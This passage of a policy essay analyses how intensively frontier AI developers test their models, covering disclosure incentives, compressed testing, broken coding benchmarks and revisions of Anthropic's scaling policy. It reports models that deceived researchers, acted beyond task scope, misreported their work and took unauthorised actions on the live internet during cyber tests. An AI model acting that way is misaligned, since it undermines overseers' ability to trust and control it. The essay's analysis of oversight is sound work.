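Mandatory disclosure would also avoid this drawback if a government could use required testing to control perfectly how much a company finds out. In practice, regulators know too little to do this well, and the tests they require are narrow. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one.

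A bad test result can bring an AI developer restrictions on development and regulatory enforcement, as well as bad publicity. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework, the framework requires safeguards during development and calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adds that anyone who reports results to the government may face regulatory enforcement for having produced them.

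In the Osier illustration, suppose finding the flaw costs the company $400 million in repairs and delay, while missing it costs $500 million. Finding it saves Osier only $100 million, so Osier stops after spending $7 million on testing, which leaves a 10% chance of missing the flaw. If finding the flaw cost as much as missing it, Osier would not test at all.

The disclosure argument needs some changes before it applies to AI. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company has a reason to test because buyers will pay more for a product shown to be safe for them. Buyers have much less reason to pay more for a product shown to be safe for strangers. So letting developers keep bad results quiet may encourage little extra testing for the harms that worry the public most. Polinsky and Shavell also leave out the possibility of fixing the product after a bad result, which is often the main reason to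 test an AI model.

A developer may not be able to stay ignorant of its model's dangerous capabilities. Customers want a model that is good at computer security, and a developer that measures this for marketing will learn something about the model's ability to attack. A bad result also has not always stopped a release. OpenAI's Critical threshold required safeguards, but the company designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September 2026 and launched it the same month. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, also at the Critical level, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users.

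Confidential reporting could reduce the harm a bad result does to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers having assessors report privately to the developer, and perhaps to others, with little or no public disclosure. This may make developers more willing to let assessors in. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) also recommends keeping sensitive details out of public reports, but notes that regulators may still find a company's practices concerning. However, customers and investors can't react to a result they never see, and the developer becomes more willing to test partly because its reputation no longer depends on the outcome.

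### Reports of compressed testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They also described fewer resources and less thorough work. GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 model had days. One current tester called this "reckless" in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

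To find out how far a model could help with a biological weapon, testers can train it further on specialised data and bring in outside experts. One complaint in the report was that OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Former staff also objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints, or intermediate versions, and then releasing a different one.

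OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said no standard required the additional training and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", as quoted by Outsource Accelerator.

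This reply is partly convincing, because a program can do in one night what once took a team weeks, so fewer days do not necessarily mean less testing. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI had left out the additional training for newer models, and it helps less with risks that nobody has thought of. Windows Central reports that testers found one dangerous capability in GPT-4 only two months into the process. Better tools might find it sooner today, but a test that lasts a few days leaves little time for such discoveries.

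The reports support the claim that OpenAI shortened its testing under competitive pressure. They can't show how much risk this added, because nobody has published the hours, tools and methods used for each model. They also cover only one company in one period, though outside evaluators still had little time in 2026, when SecureBio got four days with Astra. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) claims more broadly that developers scope evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch and shorten adversarial testing when competition is strong, but it does not measure how often this happens.

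### Models held back in 2026

Developers have also acted against their immediate commercial interests. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI's milder public explanation was that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

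Bloomberg reports that OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, while the model was still unreleased. Charnock and colleagues cite this as an example of disclosure before release. It also shows that developers don't always keep unfavourable results to themselves, although a jump in hacking ability can impress customers as well as alarm them.

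These decisions are strong evidence against the crudest form of the under-testing argument, that a developer ignores any result that would delay a launch. OpenAI held back an expected flagship model even while competing closely with Anthropic.

They are weaker evidence about how much a developer tests when the harm would fall on others. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a problem for the customer who pays for it, so Tsoy's model would predict some restraint here even if the developer had no concern for the public. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its agents had accessed outside systems during testing. And a cancelled release shows only how a company handled a flaw it had found, when another month of testing might have found others.

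The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after withholding its predecessor, GPT-6.1, and days before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes results similar to those of GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a problem similar to one of the two OpenAI had cited for withholding GPT-6.1.

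## Whether a regulator knows enough to set the tests

Even if developers have reason to test too little, a regulator might choose worse. Developers know much about their models that outsiders don't. A rule written by outsiders may require the wrong tests, go out of date within months, or need staff that no public body has. Companies may treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. Politicians or the industry may distort the standard, and testing can itself cause harm. Together, these are the strongest case for letting developers decide how intensively to test.

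### What developers know about their own models

A developer's advantage over a regulator is largest in elicitation. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies employ much of the best technical talent and know from unpublished work which techniques get the most out of their own models. The best technique can differ a lot between models, so someone skilled at testing one company's model may do badly with another's. If a regulator wrote an elicitation method into a rule, the developer's own staff could probably design a better one.

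But developers can miss serious problems too. After its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe, even though the company had the weights, the training records and the people who built the models. Outsiders have also found weaknesses that developers overlooked, such as AISI's universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. Anthropic says work by AISI and CAISI "materially improved the security of our systems", though it has an incentive to speak well of government partners.

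Some of the gap between what regulators and developers know comes from regulators' lack of access, which a developer can fix by sharing logs and earlier results and making staff available. Schuett and colleagues think reporting requirements can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Knowing a model well also doesn't settle how much risk to other people is acceptable.

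### Two tests that stopped working

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 candidate problems. Other developers soon reported scores on it too.

By February 2026 OpenAI had abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. One hidden test, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the problems or solutions from memory.

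About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that honestly solved all the others would score about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 90%, an honest model might never have reached the threshold, however capable it was.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which also failed. On its 731 public tasks, the top score among frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score about 70%, so about ten points of the top score came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

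A statute that named either test would have needed amending almost at once. METR's task suite is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. This is good evidence against writing particular tests into law.

It is weaker evidence for leaving the choice to developers. OpenAI created the first test and endorsed the second, and it uses results from such tests in decisions under its own safety framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI could change course by publishing a blog post, and a regulator could move nearly as fast if the statute let it name tests in guidance.

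The rules about which models a law covers can also become outdated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill for models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power while it responds, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding, but its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

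Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, such as those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They warn that if finding a dangerous ability triggered the law, developers would have a reason not to look for one. Their proposal helps decide which companies must test, but doesn't settle how intensive the tests should be.

### How specific a rule should be

A law could require developers to make their models "safe and secure", or it could require them to follow a particular test protocol. Schuett and colleagues call the first a principle and the second a rule, with many possibilities in between. Their 2024 proposal is a set of questions for choosing how specific a requirement should be. For model testing, the answers come out roughly as follows:

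| Question | Their view of frontier AI in 2024 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| How well does anyone understand the risks? | Poorly, and they change quickly | A principle |
| Is it clear what would reduce them? | Often not, since evaluation methods are immature | A principle |
| How much does legal certainty matter? | Less than usual, because a few rich companies can cope without it | A principle |
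| Do companies' incentives match the public interest? | No | Close oversight, whichever form the requirement takes |

They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. The job should go to whichever body has the expertise, can update the requirement quickly and has incentives close to the public's. A higher body should be wary of delegating the job to one it can't supervise or overrule.

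Schuett and colleagues conclude that all three bodies should keep their requirements for evaluations and red-teaming fairly abstract for now. The most abstract version would tell companies only to use adequate methods. A slightly more specific one would list the kinds of capability to test, involve independent third parties, and require companies to take the results into account when deciding on a release.

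Under this proposal, regulators would still need powers to investigate and to correct bad practice, and might station staff permanently in developers' offices. Schuett and colleagues think it is much easier to judge whether a company's testing is adequate than to write the tests, and they expect requirements to become more specific as regulators learn. American nuclear regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, but its regulators started out with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology.

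The failure of the two coding tests supports their caution about naming tests. Their claim that best practices don't exist is now less true, at least for testing conditions, because several evaluators have adopted a standard on how much time they need. The oversight they wanted has been slow to arrive in the United States. MeriTalk reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing. If nobody can inspect how a company interprets a principle, the company still decides how hard to test.

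### Staff, computing power and clearances

Public testers are short of people. AISI has only about 100 technical staff, and adding CAISI and non-profits such as METR brings the total to a few hundred. The EU AI Office, which has legal powers to evaluate models, needs people with the same rare skills. After one set of incidents, Anthropic alone is seconding 150 of its product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. That is roughly the scale of AISI's whole technical staff.

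In their 2024 proposal, Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body auditing frontier AI in the United States would need hundreds of staff. They scaled the staffing of regulators in other industries to an American AI industry then worth $25 billion. Matching aviation would take 600 to 900 people, medical devices 100 to 200, and nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. The wide range shows how rough the method is, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that an industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

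Counting the tests gives a smaller number. Stein and colleagues estimate that testing for a single threat takes up to a dozen auditors. Suppose five developers each release a major model every 110 days, and each release is tested for three threats, with a separate team of 12 spending 20 business days on each threat. There would be about 17 releases a year, requiring 50 to 60 full-time testers. Three releases in the same month would need 108 people at once, about as many as AISI has. So a body of AISI's size could test major releases for a few grave risks, but it would have little time left for updates, new methods or other work.

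Money is less of a constraint. AISI's £66 million a year would pay for more than 100 of the most basic audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. Computing power could become expensive, but a law could require the developer to supply it.

The government has the advantage on security clearances. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace those reviews. Schuett and colleagues think regulators could write useful rules for protecting models from theft, because national security agencies know things about attackers that many companies don't. Gottheimer's bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would limit the delay an understaffed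 agency could cause, but the public might get a model the agency had not finished checking.

Stein and colleagues wanted public bodies to be directly involved in the most sensitive tests and private auditors to do most of the rest. AISI and CAISI have since shown through their pre-release work that public bodies can do some of the sensitive testing, but private groups such as METR and SecureBio do it too. The proposed division therefore looks less necessary than it did in 2024, and private auditors might relieve some of the shortage.

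### When a minimum becomes the most anyone does

Specific rules can encourage companies to tick boxes or game the test. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which designed diesel cars to pass emissions tests they would have failed on the road. They also worry that a company told exactly which safety measures to use has less reason to invent better ones. A careful AI developer might cut its testing back to the legal minimum and point to the law if anything went wrong.

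Whether this would make the public worse off depends on which developers cut back. Suppose three developers test for 5, 15 and 40 days (the numbers are invented), and a law then requires 20. Suppose also that each day of testing reduces the chance of missing a serious flaw as each million dollars did in the Osier illustration. In the worst case, the most careful developer drops from 40 days to 20.

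| Developer | Days before the law | Chance of a missed flaw | Days after | Chance of a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12.1% | 20 | 2.7% |
| B | 15 | 4.5% | 20 | 2.7% |
| C | 40 | 0.4% | 20 | 2.7% |

Total testing stays at 60 days, and the expected number of missed flaws falls from 0.17 to 0.08 because testing finds more flaws in its early days than in its later ones. But if a flaw in C's model could do ten times as much harm as one in the others, expected harm would rise by about 60%. A minimum could therefore be worse than none if it leads the developer of the most dangerous model to test less.

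C would still have the reasons it had before to test for 40 days, including its reputation and its customers. A legislature can add a legal reason by keeping a general duty to test adequately alongside the 20-day minimum. Meeting the minimum would then be no defence if a reasonable developer would have done more.

### Who might bend the standard

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its latest models after the Trump administration, concerned about AI hacking, took action against them. Dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the government might weaken American cyber defences. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, objects to the precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Josh Kamdjou,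 who runs an email security company, says that access to Anthropic's Mythos model shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet and that people don't know exactly how to regulate such models.

The episode is a warning about giving politicians a say over individual models, but it is a better argument against wide discretion than against fixed standards. An agency that had to apply a published pass mark to every developer would find it harder to single one out.

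Industry could also gain control of the standard. Regulators need developers' knowledge, and Schuett and colleagues recommend a collaborative relationship while warning that it could lead to capture. If companies dominate a standards body, they may write tests that their models already pass. But industry already controls the standard when developers choose the intensity themselves. A captured regulator might require no more than companies already do, though it could still do harm by giving weak testing official approval.

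### Accidents during testing

Cybersecurity tests caused real incidents in 2026. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its evaluations, found that Claude may have reached the internet, and stopped all the evaluations the same day. The incidents involved three models and dated back to April. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, which let the models reach real organisations' systems. It later added that the models had been too willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

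Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, but paused its own evaluations only briefly. It also paused some higher-risk training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reuters reports that it had added safeguards and resumed external testing by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* sets out practices for outside testers.

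More demanding tests can be more dangerous. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that customers get, as good tests of underlying ability often require. Each additional outside tester also adds an environment that someone has to secure. A law requiring external hacking tests before every release would have had to delay releases during the pause or let developers skip the tests.

Testing can cause accidents whether the regulator or the developer sets its intensity. A developer's models caused accidents in tests that it had agreed to, and AISI reported in August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing. Some of the harm falls on people outside the company, so a developer may spend too little on containing its tests for the same reason that it may test too little. A rule about intensity therefore needs to come with a rule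 about containment and a way to suspend testing quickly.

### Designing a test and setting a minimum

A regulator can be badly wrong about the right amount of testing and still improve on the developer's choice. In the first Osier illustration, the company spent $23 million on testing, and the best amount was $53 million. The total cost to everyone, counting both testing and expected harm, was $223 million under Osier's choice and would have been $63 million under the best one. Any required minimum between $23 million and about $223 million would improve on Osier's choice if the extra money bought tests as good as Osier's own.

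Mistakes about which tests to run do more harm. Suppose the regulator chooses the extra tests itself, and each dollar spent on them reduces risk at a tenth of the rate of Osier's tests. Even with the best budget for them, about $69 million, the total gain to everyone is only $31 million, compared with $160 million if the extra tests were as good as Osier's. At a twentieth of the rate, the extra tests aren't worth running.

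A regulator's limited knowledge of testing is a strong reason to let specialists, at the developer or outside it, choose the exercises and elicitation methods. The regulator can still set how long the specialists get and which version of the model they test without knowing the best hacking exercise, so its limited knowledge is a much weaker reason to leave those decisions to the developer. The regulator does have to revise its requirements as testing methods improve.

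A regulator's room for error depends on how much of the harm falls on others. If a missed flaw in Osier's model did $1 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, and Osier still bore $500 million of it, a minimum would help only if it were set between $23 million and about $39 million, and it could save at most $3 million. The regulator would then need to know the right amount of testing quite precisely, and could easily do more harm than good.

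## What developers promise in their safety frameworks and how far they keep to it

A developer that decides its own level of testing usually records the decision in a safety framework. If the framework's promises were precise and the developer kept them, the public would have some protection against under-testing without any regulator needing to know how to design a test.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that point.

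This is a strong promise about what follows a bad result, but it leaves testing intensity almost entirely open. The companies did not agree on a number of hours, a level of access or a pass mark. In principle, a company could set a high threshold, test for two days and still keep its promise.

### One policy in eight versions

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and takes some credit for this. Anthropic keeps a public log of every version, so outsiders can follow how its promises have changed.

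Anthropic's original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to add stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about what such models could do.

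The log and the policy texts show how the parts that bear on testing have changed:

| | Versions of 2023 to 2025 | Version 3, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Evaluations every three months; every six from October 2024 | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Pass mark for AI that does AI research | From March 2025, two levels: doing all entry-level research work, and dramatically speeding up progress | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubling of the pace of progress |
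| If safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe | Anthropic may pause, but has no general duty to |
| Safeguards for the most capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Plans for Anthropic, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |

The interval between tests is the only entry that an outsider could check with a calendar, but it covers more progress as AI development speeds up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-month gap between tests would allow about four times as much progress as the original three-month gap did.

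Version 3 also introduced the Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. An outside expert must review the report "in certain circumstances". In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, the power to request such a review and to approve the reviewers.

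### How a developer can move its own bar

The simplest way is to rewrite the framework. Anthropic published eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them within about three months in 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as the one that gave the trustees their new powers, while others only clarified the wording.

But a small edit can also lower the standard. The ASL-3 security standard describes which thieves Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model. Until May 2025, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. That month, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, and called the revision minor. There may have been good reasons for the change, since stopping a skilled employee is very hard. But Anthropic relaxed its own requirement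 at about the time it had to meet it, since it also put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for its models in May.

Developers can also tie their standard to what rivals do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's policy no longer commits the company to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has already released one.

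Whether such a clause is reasonable depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone write attack code. Osier's filter then protects the public much less, because criminals can use the rival's model instead. Removing the filter would add little risk if the two models are about equally capable. But suppose Osier's own model tends to break into other people's systems while doing its work. A rival's unsafe model does nothing to reduce this harm, and releasing Osier's as well would add a second source of accidents. A clause that treats both cases alike lets the least careful developer lower the standard even where its carelessness doesn't justify others in relaxing their safeguards.

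Vague wording also weakens the commitments. Anthropic's duty to seek outside review applies only "in certain circumstances", and in February 2026 it judged that none of its current models required a review, though it was running pilots anyway. By the time of the August Risk Report, the trustees had not used their power to request one, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety work, as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". thezvi concludes that readers should treat version 3 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

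### The promise to pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had included this as a public commitment. Under an earlier version, this could mean temporarily pausing training if the models improved faster than the safeguards. In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

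Anthropic defended the change partly by arguing that one company's pause might make the world less safe. In its view, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while careful developers would fall behind the frontier and lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

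Anthropic also argued that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels. For example, SL5, a security standard defined by the research organisation RAND, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers meeting it "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It had hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, but the US federal government mostly hadn't.

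The third part of the defence is about testing itself. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now know enough biology to pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before studies like this end.

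The critics' main complaint is about trust. Thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting openly, and in advance, that it would not keep its promises. He still thinks that it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, replies that making specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious goals are the better strategy.

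The argument about rivals is serious when a pause would be long and the safeguards could not be achieved. A company that stopped for two years while others continued would probably have little influence by the end. The argument is much weaker against setting a minimum amount of testing. Anthropic could add two weeks of red-teaming, or give an outside evaluator a month of access, without losing its place at the frontier, and neither requires government help.

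Ambiguous results don't clearly favour the change either. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold can treat the model as though it has. Anthropic did this several times. Earlier in February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. So it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Under a rule like this, greater capability alone triggers the extra work, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

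### The record of compliance

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and published the places where it had fallen short, which Anthropic (2026) still lists alongside the later revisions:

- It completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy for autonomous abilities without also updating the policy, which an ambiguity in the text arguably required.
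- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. One of these is to let a model attempt a task several times and keep the best result, and another is to have it reason step by step.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. The margin was supposed to give warning before a model scaled up sixfold became dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missed deadline would be the easiest for an outsider to criticise, but it probably mattered least, because staff used the extra days to improve their elicitation. The missing techniques could have mattered much more, since better elicitation alone took the fictional Osier 5 past its company's threshold.

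Anthropic then changed the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the testing interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush, and noted in the policy that nobody could yet predict the safety margin with confidence. It also began to track gaps in elicitation. These are sensible responses to practical problems, but they also show how a company that both sets the rules and runs the tests can return to compliance without testing any harder.

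A later lapse was more worrying. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the disclosure to a less favourable view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone grading the company from its published documents during those months would have had no reason to mark it down.

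A grader working from public documents can check whether a promised report exists, came out on time and covers the promised subjects, but usually can't check whether the tests were any good or whether the safeguards were running. This is the main weakness of any score based on such documents. Models that a company uses only internally are especially hard to grade, because Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on them.

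Companies can also lose marks under this kind of scoring for being honest about their lapses. Anthropic's four lapses are public because Anthropic published them. A company that tested less and wrote nothing down would have no lapses for a grader to find. A grader who assumes compliance when a company publishes nothing rewards secrecy, while one who assumes failure is mostly measuring how much the company publishes.

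People who can see private material might be better able to tell whether companies comply with their safety frameworks, but few have looked into it. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outsiders were checking compliance with the frameworks as a whole.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial exception. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research finding that people answer such surveys inaccurately. A compliance score would have counted the report as a success because Anthropic published it as promised, even though the evidence in it did not justify the conclusion.

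### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In November 2026, Anthropic, METR and individual researchers disagreed over whether the company had crossed a threshold it had set for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, there is less and less time to check that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

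Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it does not think it is close to. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out what the policy requires for this:

- Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace.
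- It compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or computing power would not count.
- If the trend continued, even greater acceleration would have to be likely.

Several of these conditions leave room for judgement. Suppose, hypothetically, that models usually gained 10 points a year on some index before AI began to help, but gained points at a rate of 12 a year during one fast period. A later gain of 21 points in a year would be 2.1 times the usual pace but only 1.75 times the fastest. Someone also has to decide how long a fast period must last to count as "extended".

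The threshold also depends on what is supposed to double. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that the wording could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities, and said that this did not significantly change the policy. The two measures differ greatly. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found these self-reports hard to interpret, but if the threshold referred to productivity, even a heavily discounted estimate would put Anthropic past it.

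On the capabilities reading, the answer was very close to the line, and different people came down on different sides of it:

| Who judged | When in 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its Risk Report | August | Not met: AI progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| METR, reviewing that report | 5 November | Plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it |
| Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading | November | It looks as though Anthropic has already crossed it |
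| Anthropic, on its new model Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| Anthropic, in a stock-market filing | 10 November | Met, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about how close they were to the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement, "less than a factor of 2", was therefore accurate, but readers could hardly have guessed how close to 2 the figure was. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that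 the July models had not crossed the threshold.

No available measurement could have settled the matter. In a separate assessment in the autumn, METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be well below or well above 2. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI would easily have caused a "substantial part" of a doubling. But if the policy had required AI to double the pace by itself, the same estimates would fall short, because they imply that AI alone raised the pace about 1.7 times.

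Cotra's reading comes from thezvi, who was not surprised by METR's result but was surprised that others had not expected it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers without Cotra's access have to take much of this on trust.

The company's two November statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where its research is heading. There is also good reason to count expectations, since the faster research has already happened by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a threshold that depended only on past results would lead to the same mistake.

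But a threshold that depends on a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. So although it declared the threshold met in November, it could have waited until the following spring, and nobody outside the company could have shown that it was wrong.

It is also unclear what the company must now do, though the policy contains plans for this stage. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to check systematically whether its models behave as intended, and wants its own red-teaming to find more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. This last goal is one of the few cases where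 Anthropic sets a level of effort for testing. Its advantage is that it gets harder to meet as outside attackers get better, but it is only a goal, and the company will grade its own progress.

In the filing, Anthropic committed only to "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and to publishing more reports. A few days earlier, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, had promised to share the company's own analysis and new safety measures in the coming weeks. Zinner, writing two days after the filing, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

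### How far reputation binds a developer

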